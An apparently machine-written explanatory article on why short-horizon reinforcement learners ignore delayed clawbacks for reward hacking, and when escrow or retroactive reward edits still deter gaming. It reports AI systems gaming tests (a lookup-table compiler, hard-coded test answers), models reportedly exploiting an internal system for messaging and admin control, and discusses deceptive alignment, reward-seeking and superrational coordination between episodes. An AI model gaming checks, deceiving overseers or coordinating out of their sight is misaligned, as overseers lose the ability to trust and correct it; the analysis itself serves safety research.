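# Why short-horizon learners ignore delayed clawbacks, and when escrow still deters gaming

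## Provisional rewards, late audits and three kinds of short horizon

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that behaviour with a high score, or reward, becomes more common. Checking work properly takes longer than scoring it, so developers often base the reward on a quick check, such as a set of automated tests, and leave the fuller check, the audit, until later. A reward given before the audit is a provisional reward. Sometimes the audit reveals gaming, also known as reward hacking, which means the system got its high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing what the developers wanted. The developers may then want to reverse the reward. Whether the reversal teaches the system anything depends on how late it comes, how many steps ahead the training counts rewards, and how the developers apply the correction.

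*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of gaming. Coding agents attempted 30 large programming tasks, and each result was scored on two sets of tests: a visible set that the agent could run while working, and a hidden set that combined the same features as real use would. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and built a 2,900-line table matching each test program to its answer. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose between the two by visible score, so it kept the table.

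That experiment used the visible score only to choose among finished programs, not to train a model. But suppose the score had been a training reward, and the hidden tests a review three weeks later. The table would have earned 0.97 and the real compiler 0.53, so for three weeks training would have pushed the agent towards tables. Something close to this has happened in actual training. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, reports that the model occasionally returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, and traces this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare and mostly appeared after several failed attempts at a real solution. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, and Anthropic added partial fixes before release.

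### How rewards become behaviour

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Each action makes one step. An episode is the stretch of steps whose rewards are summed to judge the actions taken in it. For a language model, this is usually one whole response.

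The sum that judges an action is the return. For an action taken at step *t* it is

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} R_{t+1+k}\,\gamma^{k}$$

where each *R* is a reward and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. The first reward after the action counts in full, and a reward *k* steps further on counts at γ to the power *k* of its face value. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further on counts at about 35%. Economists more often speak of a discount rate, which runs the other way: a high discount rate means a low γ.

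Learning then goes in a cycle. The policy runs for an episode while the training software records every action and reward. The software works out the return that followed each action and changes the policy's parameters slightly. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, the change for each action is proportional to

$$G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The second factor is the direction to move the parameters θ to make action *A* more probable in situation *S*, and the return sets how far to move. Most practical versions first subtract a baseline from the return, an estimate of the usual return in that situation, so that actions that did better than usual become more probable and those that did worse become less probable.

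In this calculation, a late penalty weakens gaming only if it counts toward the gamed action's return, and only by the weight it carries there. Otherwise, the update for that action is the same as it would have been with no audit.

Credit assignment is the part of the algorithm that determines which earlier actions a reward strengthens or weakens. Monte Carlo methods, which Yang and colleagues find in nearly all language-model training, use the full observed return, so a reward at the end of an episode reaches every action before it. Bootstrapping methods replace the later part of the return with a learned prediction. A penalty at the end of a long episode then spreads backward gradually, because the predictions for later steps must reflect it before those for earlier steps can. A late correction may therefore count in principle and still take many rounds of training to reach the action that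 caused it.

### Three kinds of short horizon

A learner's horizon is the number of steps after an action within which a reward can still affect what the learner learns about that action. A horizon can be short because the discount factor γ is low, because the episode ends early, or because the objective counts only the immediate reward. A larger penalty can help when γ is low, but not in the other two cases.

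A low discount factor γ shrinks late rewards. The usual rule of thumb puts the horizon at about 1/(1−γ) steps, because the weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as if that many rewards counted in full and the rest not at all. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule to space out the discount factors they test, from 0.5 (a horizon of 2 steps) through 0.938 (16 steps) to 0.998 (about 500).

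The rule is rough. At γ = 0.9 it gives ten steps, but about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps *H* beyond which no more than a chosen small share η of the total weight remains. The remaining share is γ to the power *H*, so at γ = 0.9 it takes 44 steps to fall to 1%. Raising γ lengthens the horizon, but as Marcus Hutter pointed out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. A sufficiently slow audit can easily create such a task.

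Samiei and colleagues also describe a toy problem that resembles a reward that somebody later takes back. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing on the first step, 50 on the second, and −50 on the third, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². An agent that picks the higher return goes right at γ = 0.5, where the right branch returns 12.5, and left at γ = 0.9, where it returns 4.5. Of the values they tabulate, the agent goes right from 0.3 to 0.7 and left from 0.8 upwards. It also goes left at 0.1 and 0.2, mainly because the gain of 50 is itself a step away. At 0.1 that gain is worth only 5. At 0.2 it is worth 10, which would tie with the left branch, but the discounted penalty takes off another 2.

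Truncation means ending the episode at a fixed point, so that later rewards do not count. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats this as a discount function that falls to zero at some step *m*, after which the agent "does not care what happens". Suppose the episode at the fork ends after the second reward and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. The right branch is now worth 50 and the left 10. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 changes nothing, because the penalty is not in the sum. Under discounting alone, a large enough penalty offsets the discount, though the required size grows as 1/γ to the power of the delay. Truncation also leaves fewer rewards in the returns of later actions. In a hundred-step episode, the first action's return includes a hundred rewards, while the last action's includes one.

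A myopic objective scores each action only by its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. Even a penalty on the next step of the same episode has no effect on what the learner learns about the earlier action. Developers sometimes choose such an objective on purpose. In Samiei and colleagues' fork, a myopic learner happens to go left because the immediate reward there is 10, against 0 on the right. Gaming a test suite, however, tends to be rewarded immediately. If the 50 moves to the first step and the −50 to the second, the myopic learner compares 50 with 10 and takes the trap, however large the penalty is.

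A training run can have one of these kinds of short horizon without the others, or it can combine them. People who use "short-sighted" and "heavily discounting" as synonyms can miss this. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training sets the discount factor γ to 1, so discounting rarely limits the horizon there.

### Clawback, escrow and retroactive edit

Once an audit has found gaming, developers still have to use the finding in training. With a clawback, they give the reward immediately and add a separate negative reward after the audit. With escrow, they withhold the reward until the audit is done, then grant or cancel it. With a retroactive edit, they change the recorded reward for the original action and train on the corrected record.

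With a clawback, the reward for the lookup-table compiler would be 0.97 on the day and −0.97 three weeks later, when the imagined review found the trick. With escrow, the reward would be zero both times, whereas the reward for a real compiler would be released at three weeks. A retroactive edit would change the 0.97 in the old record to 0.

### Delay in days and delay in steps

The formula for the return measures delay in steps, not clock time. If the training software waits for the review before scoring an episode, the verdict can be the reward for the episode's last action, with no steps in between, even if the review takes three weeks. Conversely, a check that finishes ten seconds after the gamed action can be hundreds of steps away if the agent has been producing tokens all that time.

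The calendar length of a training run still sets an outer limit on the learner's horizon. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives the example of a run that starts on January 1 and finishes on July 1. No update in that run can respond to a consequence that arrives more than six months after the action behind it, because training has ended by then. An audit that reports in August is too late under any discount factor. The actual horizon is the span of consequences to which the updates respond. It can be much shorter than six months, and Carlsmith warns against assuming that it matches whatever unit the developers call an episode.

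Slow audits are also a problem because training usually continues until they finish. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control. OpenAI learned of the exploit only when the system crashed in early July 2026. By then, according to Rogero, continued training had reinforced the search for exploits. A correction made that late has to undo two months of learning as well as outweigh the original reward.

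### What the training counts and what the model reasons about

So far, "horizon" has meant which rewards the training objective counts and how much weight it gives them. A trained model may also consider the future in its own reasoning, and how far ahead it looks need not match the training horizon. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but Carlsmith notes in the longer report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that this leaves open what goals, if any, the model acquires. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn exactly that goal, or it could learn to want gold coins over all time and do just as well in training, because nothing after the tenth minute affects the updates.

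A model can also hack its reward without reasoning about reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward hacking, a kind of behaviour, from reward-seeking, in which a model forms a view of what its grader rewards and acts on it. A model might always mark difficult tests as ones to skip out of a narrow habit that training reinforced, without considering the grader. Telling such a model about an audit would presumably do little, whereas a reward-seeker might respond to the announcement before any penalty had entered its training. Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by giving copies of one model opposite beliefs about what the grader preferred and measuring how far its behaviour followed. In successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken before safety training, the effect tended to grow as reinforcement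 learning went on, so the possibility that a model would respond to the announcement alone is more than theoretical.

Reward-seekers may also differ in how far ahead they look. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* distinguishes models that want reward only on the current episode from models that also want it for later episodes or for other copies of themselves. For reward-seekers in the near future, it tentatively puts 55% on the first kind and 45% on the second. The one large experiment that bears on this fits the first kind. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments they knew could be gamed. The model went to great lengths to satisfy graders but gave no evidence of seeking reward beyond the episode. A model that wants only on-episode reward has a reason of its own to take an audit into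 account only if the verdict can still change the reward for its current episode.

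## A worked example: how late can a reversal come and still deter?

Suppose an agent can do a task honestly for a reward of *h*, or game it for a larger reward of *g*. The result of an audit arrives *k* steps after that reward, and the audit catches gaming with probability *q*. Under a clawback, an agent caught gaming then receives a separate reward of −*c*. Honest work always passes the audit, and nothing else in the episode depends on the choice, so training favours whichever action has the higher expected return.

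The numbers below use *h* = 0.6, *g* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 1 unless otherwise noted. The difference between *h* and *g* is close to the gap in visible score between Codex's real compiler and its lookup table. The detection rate, *q*, is a guess. With *c* = 1, the clawback takes back exactly what gaming earned.

### The clawback condition

Honest work has a return of *h*. With the penalty discounted over *k* steps, gaming has an expected return of *g* − *q*γ<sup>*k*</sup>*c*. Honest work comes out ahead when

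$$q\,\gamma^k c > g - h$$

The left side is the expected penalty after discounting, and the right side is how much more gaming earns than honest work. With no delay, the condition is 0.5 > 0.4, so the clawback deters gaming. With a delay of *k* steps, the condition becomes γ<sup>*k*</sup> > 0.8, so the clawback deters gaming only if discounting reduces the penalty by less than a fifth. Deterrence fails after about 2 steps at γ = 0.9, about 22 at γ = 0.99, and about 223 at γ = 0.999.

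These limits are much shorter than the usual horizons for the same discount factors, which are 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Solving the condition for the delay shows why:

$$k^* = \frac{\ln\!\big(qc/(g-h)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{qc}{g-h}$$

The longest delay that still deters gaming is roughly the horizon times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected penalty to the gain from gaming. Here the ratio is 1.25 and its logarithm is about 0.22, so audit results must arrive within about the first 22% of the horizon. For a delay as long as the whole horizon to still deter gaming, the expected penalty would have to be about 2.7 times the gain. If the ratio is 1 or less, even an instant audit won't deter gaming. With a penalty of 1, this happens when the audit catches 40% of gaming or less.

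Auditing mistakes shorten the limit further. If the audit also wrongly flags 5% of honest work and takes back its reward of 0.6, honest work loses some of its advantage, and the longest delay that still deters gaming at γ = 0.99 falls from 22 steps to 16.

Developers who cannot speed up the audit can raise the penalty instead. The penalty has to exceed (*g* − *h*)/(*q*γ<sup>*k*</sup>), which on these numbers is 0.8/γ<sup>*k*</sup>:

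| Delay before the audit | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 100 steps | about 30,000 | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| 500 steps | about 6 × 10²² | 122 | 1.3 |

At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 2.2 is enough to deter gaming when the audit is 100 steps away. The required penalty doubles with every further 69 steps, or every 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9. A modest change in γ therefore affects deterrence far more than a modest change in the penalty.

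### Where a larger penalty stops helping

Under truncation or a myopic objective, no late penalty is large enough: gaming returns 1 and honest work 0.6 whatever the value of *c*.

Truncation can also remove the penalty for some actions but not others. Suppose an agent makes a choice at each step of a 100-step episode, and each choice is audited 20 steps later. At γ = 0.99, a 20-step delay is just short enough to deter gaming. But the audit results for the last 20 choices would arrive after the episode ends, so an agent that can tell how much time remains does best by working honestly for 80 steps and then gaming for 20.

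Hiding the time step from the agent does not necessarily deter gaming. An agent that cannot tell early steps from late ones has to treat them all alike, and only 80% of its choices across the episode face a penalty. The average expected penalty is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.82, or about 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 that gaming gains, so the agent does best by gaming throughout. In an episode of 1,000 steps, only 2% of the steps face no penalty, so the average expected penalty is just over 0.4 and the agent does best by staying honest.

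Even where discounting is the only other obstacle, the training software may shrink a large penalty. Some set-ups clip rewards, which means they replace any value outside a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, with the nearest end of the range. A penalty of 122 then counts as 1 in training, and the limit at γ = 0.99 goes back to 22 steps. With a clipped penalty, even an audit that catches every case of gaming deters only up to a delay of 91 steps. Developers could get round clipping by spreading the penalty out, giving a reward of −1 at every step from the audit onwards. In an episode with no end, this would raise the limit to about 480 steps even at the original detection rate of 50%, but it requires the episode to continue long after the audit.

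Other set-ups normalise rewards, rescaling them all by a common factor. ICLR Blogposts' *bsuite applications* explains that developers usually initialise neural networks to expect target values between −1 and 1, so rewards in that range speed up training. It tested common design choices on small diagnostic tasks, using a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns to predict the value of each action. Normalisation helped the DQN cope with rewards of different sizes, and it did no drastic harm elsewhere.

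Dividing every reward by the same number does not change the ranking of actions. But if the largest penalty, 122, is scaled down to −1, the reward for undetected gaming shrinks to 0.008, only 0.003 more than the reward for honest work. The network then has to learn differences of a few thousandths from data that occasionally contain a −1. It may well learn to avoid whatever preceded the −1 and little else about the task.

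Rare audits make the noise worse. Suppose two audits have the same expected penalty of 0.5 and no delay. One catches half of all gamed episodes and deducts 1, while the other catches 1% and deducts 50. Under either audit, gaming returns 0.5 on average, against 0.6 for honest work. An agent that knew these averages would choose honest work, but a learner has to estimate them from samples. With the frequent audit, about 100 gamed episodes are enough to put the average return from gaming two standard errors below 0.6. With the rare audit, it takes about 9,900. Until then, a batch of 50 gamed episodes has about a 60% chance of containing no penalty, and training on such a batch reinforces gaming.

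Raising γ also lets later audits deter. With the numbers here, an audit 100 steps away deters once γ exceeds 0.9978, and one 500 steps away once γ exceeds 0.99955. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, describe the same kind of threshold in general form. For the decision problems they discuss, there is a critical discount factor below 1 above which the best discounted policy also earns the best long-run average reward. This value can be so close to 1 that training becomes unstable. One of their examples is a U-shaped maze with a reward of 1 at the end of one arm, a decoy reward of 0.9 in the other, and a penalty of 1 for crossing a corridor. At γ = 0.99, the best policy from many starting points is to take the decoy. The clawback arithmetic gives the same answer if we ignore the corridor, because at this γ, getting 1 instead of 0.9 is worth only about 10 extra steps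 of waiting.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to audits to keep γ slightly below 1. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A small language model succeeded on 95% to 96% of tasks with discount factors of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and on 93.4% with no discounting. The gap is small and based on three random seeds per setting, but it gives developers no reason to remove the discount. At 0.98, the best-performing setting, a clawback with the numbers used here can be delayed by up to 11 steps and still deter gaming.

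### Escrow on the same numbers

With escrow, the developers release *h* for honest work after *k* steps, *g* for gaming that the audit has missed, and nothing for gaming that it has caught. Seen from the moment of the action, the expected returns are

$$\text{honest: } \gamma^k h \qquad\qquad \text{gaming: } \gamma^k (1-q)\,g$$

The discount appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *h* > (1 − *q*)*g*, or 0.6 > 0.5. Honest work is therefore worth more than gaming at any delay and any γ above 0. At γ = 0.9 and a delay of 100 steps, for example, honest work is worth about 0.000016 and gaming about 0.000013.

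So in this model, escrow can work even if the agent doesn't plan far ahead. With a clawback, the agent gains from gaming early and is penalized later, so discounting shrinks the penalty relative to the gain. Escrow delays the gain until the verdict, so a short-sighted agent discounts the rewards for honest work and gaming by the same factor. The same argument would apply when an employer defers a bonus, since people also discount later rewards.

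The cancellation depends on everything that differs between the two actions arriving on the same date. In practice something usually arrives earlier.

**Effort.** Many training set-ups subtract a small penalty for each step or token, and gaming often takes fewer of them. Suppose gaming saves 0.05 at the time of the action. Honest work now has to satisfy 0.6γ<sup>*k*</sup> > 0.05 + 0.5γ<sup>*k*</sup>, so γ<sup>*k*</sup> has to stay above 0.5. The limit is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and less than 7 at γ = 0.9. A saving of a twentieth of the reward is enough to make the horizon matter again, because honest work's advantage under escrow is only a tenth of the reward. If gaming saves 0.1, honest work loses at any delay.

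**Partial withholding.** Developers may want to give the agent some reward immediately so that it can learn from it while the rest is held back. If they give 10% immediately and withhold 90%, honest work returns 0.06 + 0.54γ<sup>*k*</sup> and gaming returns 0.1 + 0.45γ<sup>*k*</sup>. At γ = 0.99, honest work returns more up to a delay of about 81 steps. Gaming always earns a larger immediate reward, which the audit never recovers, so with these numbers the developers have to withhold more than 80% for escrow to deter gaming even with no delay.

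Now suppose honest work and gaming each require 0.1 of effort at the time of the action, and the agent can decline the task for a return of zero. Honest work still beats gaming at every delay, but it is worth only 0.6γ<sup>*k*</sup> − 0.1. At γ = 0.99, this turns negative when the delay exceeds about 178 steps, while gaming stops being worthwhile at about 160. A long escrow therefore does prevent gaming here, but beyond about 178 steps the agent also stops doing the honest work.

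The derivation assumed that both actions wait equally long for their reward. If the audit starts when the agent hands in its work, and honest work takes longer to finish, the honest reward arrives later and is discounted more. Honest work that takes *d* extra steps is worth more than gaming only while γ<sup>*d*</sup> > 0.5/0.6. This allows 18 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and fewer than two at γ = 0.9. Writing a real compiler surely takes over 18 steps more than copying out a table of answers.

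*ProCredit* (2026) shows how strongly a discount can favour short routes in language-model agents. It compared groups of successful attempts at the same task, so only length should separate them. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups. At γ = 1, the same attempts gave a figure of only 5% to 16%. Models trained with the discount used fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. The study did not compare honest with gamed work, but the mechanism would favour a quick trick just as readily. Developers can avoid this by fixing the release date relative to the start of the task, so that the rewards for honest and gamed work arrive at the same step however long the work takes.

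Escrow also leaves a faint signal after a long delay, because the gap between honest work and gaming shrinks to 0.1γ<sup>*k*</sup>. This would hardly matter if escrowed rewards were the only rewards in training. The software could multiply them all back up, and telling the two actions apart would take no more episodes, because the randomness of the audit shrinks by the same factor as the gap. But if the agent also earns ordinary, prompt rewards, their random variation does not shrink and can hide the escrowed difference.

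The software can even erase the difference. *GraphHCA* (2026), a method for assigning credit in long tasks, estimates how promising each situation is, discounts the estimate by its distance from success, and applies a floor that raises anything below 0.01 to 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.55, all situations 8 or more steps from success get the same value. With 0.75, this happens from 17 steps. With the default of 0.95, the discount alone never reaches the floor within the 50 steps of an attempt. A similar floor under the escrow values used here would make honest work and gaming indistinguishable after about 407 steps at γ = 0.99. Algebraically, escrow works for every γ above 0, but in software it works only while the values for honest work and gaming stay distinct.

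Under truncation, honest work and gaming both return 0 if the release date falls after the end of the episode. The same is true under a myopic objective. Escrow then does not push training towards either behaviour. This is still a milder failure than the clawback's, which in the same position gives gaming a return of 1 and honest work 0.6. But under escrow, any small advantage at the time of the action, such as the saving of 0.05, now determines which behaviour training reinforces.

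### Changing the original reward

A retroactive edit subtracts the penalty from the reward in the record of the original action, so the exponent on γ is zero:

$$\gamma^0\,(g - qc) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 < 0.6 = h$$

The correction has weight 1 at any γ, including γ = 0, and it falls inside the episode wherever the episode ends. The audit can take 500 steps or three weeks, as long as training uses the corrected record. Corrections do have side effects, though, especially when training has already used the old figure.

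Developers can also give a late penalty more weight by exempting it from the discount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a discount to shorten a model's reasoning, applies the discount only to the reward for a correct answer and leaves the rewards for formatting at full value. A developer could leave a clawback at full value in the same way, and the condition would become *qc* > *g* − *h* at any delay within the episode. The exemption would have no effect on a clawback that comes after the episode ends.

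The table lists the expected returns for each design. The low-discount-factor column uses γ = 0.99 and an audit 100 steps after the action.

| | Low discount factor | Episode ends before the audit | Myopic objective (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | Gaming 0.82, honest 0.60. A penalty above 2.2 would reverse the order. | Gaming 1, honest 0.60, whatever the penalty. | Gaming 1, honest 0.60, whatever the penalty. |
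| Escrow | Gaming 0.18, honest 0.22. The order holds at any delay if nothing else differs. | Both 0. | Both 0. |
| Retroactive edit | Gaming 0.50, honest 0.60. | Gaming 0.50, honest 0.60. | Gaming 0.50, honest 0.60. |

With no delay and no truncation, all three designs give 0.50 for gaming and 0.60 for honest work. The differences in the table come entirely from when each design delivers its rewards.

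### Experiments on delay

The model assumes that the agent learns the expected returns correctly. Real algorithms have to discover them, and late feedback makes this harder even without an audit. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists unknown and possibly large delays among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations. A medical treatment, for instance, may show its effects only months later.

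A small test called the discounting chain isolates the trade-off between the size of a reward and its delay. It belongs to bsuite, a collection of diagnostic tasks built at DeepMind and described in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019). In the published code, the agent's first action commits it to one of five chains, which pay out at step 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100. Four of the chains pay 1 and the other pays 1.1. The higher-paying chain differs between versions of the task. The agent plays 1,000 episodes, and its score depends on its regret, which is how far its rewards fall short of the best possible.

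At γ = 0.99, a 10% bonus makes up for about 9 steps of delay. An agent that maximised its discounted return perfectly would therefore find the bonus at step 1, 3 or 10, though only narrowly at step 10, and would pass it up at step 30 or 100. It would need a γ above 0.999 to choose correctly in every version. The score uses undiscounted rewards, so the agent would lose marks for passing up the later bonuses even though doing so maximises its discounted return.

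In their baseline runs, Osband and colleagues found that a DQN agent did quite well on credit assignment, the group of tasks that includes the discounting chain, and that an actor-critic agent with a recurrent network typically did worse. An agent at γ = 0.99 can get most versions of the chain right without waiting 100 steps, so a good score for the group does not show that an agent can wait that long.

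Another bsuite task shows how abrupt a cut-off can be. The agent sees a cue at the first step and has to act on it at the last, in episodes of 1 to 100 steps. The recurrent agent did well up to 30 steps and performed essentially at random beyond that. Osband and colleagues trace the break to a setting in the training software, which carried learning signals back through the network for only 30 steps. The task does not test clawbacks, because the agent was losing an early cue rather than a late reward. But the result follows the same pattern as truncation in the model, with full effect up to a limit and none beyond it, whereas discounting would have produced a gradual decline.

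A learner's horizon can also change over time. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a test of far-sightedness in which the agent can, at every step, take a reward of 5 and return to the start, or move along a chain of six links towards a reward of 100. Waiting is the better policy as long as the chain has fewer than 20 links. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) ran a planning agent on a similar choice between a small instant reward and a large delayed one, using a form of discounting that puts more relative weight on distant rewards as the agent ages. For about 100 steps the agent always took the instant reward. It then alternated between the two, and by about step 200 it always waited for the large reward. Against such an agent, the same clawback with the same delay could fail early on and deter later.

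### Time limits and value estimates at the cut-off

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the Last Moment problem to study episodes of fixed length. The problem is close to a pure case of gaming under truncation. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump leads to an inescapable trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. With no time limit, an agent with γ above 0.5 would never jump. With a limit, the best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the trap can give any negative reward.

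An agent can do this only if it knows the time. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent without a clock cannot learn to wait for the right moment, and that its best option in any episode longer than one step is to stay put. They also saw last-moment behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When they gave the learning algorithm the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the 300-step limit, and the fall that followed did not reduce its reward.

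On standard control tasks, the clock helped the agent learn. Without it, situations that look identical lead to different returns depending on how soon the episode will end, and the algorithm averages over them. With a discount factor of 0.99, this often made performance level off early. With a discount factor of 1, the agent without a clock often diverged drastically. Developers who remove discounting to make late penalties count may therefore have to tell the agent how much time remains, which is also the information it needs to game at the end.

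Pardo and colleagues offer a different remedy for tasks that should continue past the cut-off. Many algorithms already learn a value function, which predicts the return from each situation onwards. When a time limit interrupts an episode, the software can add the predicted value of the last situation in place of the rewards that it will never observe:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_{t:T} + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, v(S_T) \;\big|\; S_t = s\,\big]$$

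Here *G*<sub>*t*:*T*</sub> is the sum of discounted rewards up to the limit *T*, and *S*<sub>*T*</sub> is the situation at *T*. They call this method partial-episode bootstrapping. In the Last Moment problem with γ = 0.99, the trap has a value of −100, since the agent loses 1 per step there forever. A jump on the last step would then score 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent would stay where it is.

Their experiments show that such estimates can help an agent learn to act well over periods far longer than its training episodes. In a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, episodes lasted only 3 steps. A standard agent learned to head for the nearer goal, while an agent with value estimates at the cut-off learned to head for the more valuable one, even from squares too far away to reach it in one episode. Hopper, trained with these estimates on episodes of 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million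 steps. In a task of pushing a cube to one target after another, training episodes of 50 steps usually left time for only one target, but the agent with value estimates reached far more targets than the standard agent in runs of 1,000 steps.

The same method could in principle let the learner account for an audit that reports after the episode ends. Suppose the episode ends *m* steps after the gamed action, and the audit would report at step *k*. A correct estimate at the cut-off is −*q*γ<sup>*k*−*m*</sup>*c*. Discounting it over the *m* steps back to the action gives −*q*γ<sup>*k*</sup>*c*, the original clawback term. The estimate therefore corrects for the truncation but not the discounting, so the limit of 22 steps at γ = 0.99 applies again. The method would help escrow more, because an estimate of the reward still to be released would restore honest work's lead at any delay. It changes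 nothing under a myopic objective, which multiplies the estimate by zero.

Getting a correct estimate is the difficult part. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, and that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach the situations that matter. This was less of a problem in Hopper because a robot in mid-hop at step 5,000 looks much like one at step 50, so the value function could reuse what it had learned. An audit at step 500 resembles nothing in the first 200 steps. If every episode ends before any audit result arrives, the value function is never trained on a penalty and will predict none. They recommend varying the starting situations, which for audits would mean starting some episodes with finished work already in place and the verdict a few steps away.

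The value function must also distinguish gamed work from honest work at the cut-off. If it can't, it can only predict the average for both. For example, when a fifth of the finished work is gamed, it will subtract a fifth of the expected penalty from gamed and honest work alike. The difference between them doesn't change, so gaming keeps its full lead of 0.4.

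## A gain now and a larger loss next time: the button problem and the self-play prisoner's dilemma

Later losses sometimes affect what short-sighted learners do, even though in theory a clawback does nothing to deter gaming if it arrives after the episode or if the learner's objective is myopic. Most of the work on this comes from researchers who wanted AI systems to ignore later gains and losses, and who looked for ways a supposedly short-sighted system might respond to them anyway. Whatever they found might also allow a penalty imposed after an episode to deter gaming during it.

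### The button environment

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes an environment with one button, which the agent can either press or leave alone in each episode. Pressing gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that always presses gets −9 in every episode after the first, and an agent that never presses gets 0.

Viewed as a clawback, the button problem has a gain of 1 from gaming and a certain penalty of 10 one episode later. If training weighted the next episode's reward by γ, refraining would have the higher return whenever 10γ > 1, or γ > 0.1. An agent that maximises reward and still presses the button must therefore give the next episode almost no weight.

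Xu and Hubinger hope for agents that press the button. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goals behaves as its developers want during training so that they will deploy it, then pursues those goals afterwards. Such a model gives something up now for a larger gain later, as does an agent that doesn't press the button. An agent that reliably presses despite the −10 would seem to have no motive to deceive.

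Developers who rely on a clawback instead need the agent to refrain, because for them pressing the button is gaming and the −10 is the penalty after the audit. It is hard to deter gaming this way and also rule out deceptive alignment, because an agent that refrains out of concern for the next episode has the kind of foresight that deceptive alignment requires.

One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* found it strange that an action could change the reward in a later episode, since reinforcement learning usually treats episodes as independent. The reply was that the example breaks this independence on purpose, because this can reveal a concern for later episodes that would otherwise stay hidden. A clawback that arrives after the episode also breaks the independence. In most training, an agent's choices in one episode don't affect its reward in the next, so its behavior in training is little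 evidence of how it would respond if they did.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

An agent has myopic cognition if it gives no weight to later outcomes when it decides what to do. Xu and Hubinger want agents to have myopic cognition, but they warn that training on a myopic objective might not produce it. A concern for later rewards can survive such training as long as it doesn't reduce immediate reward, like the wish for gold coins over all time in Carlsmith's example. Refraining from pressing the button does reduce immediate reward, so myopic training in that environment would tend to weaken the concern. An agent that had never encountered anything like the button could keep its concern for later rewards throughout training.

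An agent with myopic cognition will still leave the button alone if that is its immediate goal. Xu and Hubinger doubt that such goals will matter much in practice. An immediate aversion to gaming would be ideal for a developer who wants to prevent it, since the aversion would work at any horizon. But a penalty outside the training calculation cannot create that aversion.

That leaves agents that want reward only in the current episode. Xu and Hubinger give several reasons why these agents might not press the button, even though it seems obvious that they would.

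### Correlated choices

Suppose the agent in one episode could make a deal with the agent in the previous episode to refrain from pressing if and only if the earlier agent had refrained. An agent that accepts the deal gets 0 in its own episode, instead of the −9 it would have got by pressing. Because this gain of 9 is immediate, even an agent with no interest in the future would accept.

The two agents cannot talk, but Xu and Hubinger argue that they may not need to. If agents in successive episodes reason alike, and know that they do, an agent that decides to press can infer that its predecessor also pressed and that it will receive the −10, while an agent that decides to refrain can infer that its predecessor refrained. Refraining therefore once again looks better, by 9. Choosing as if for everyone who reasons the same way is called superrationality.

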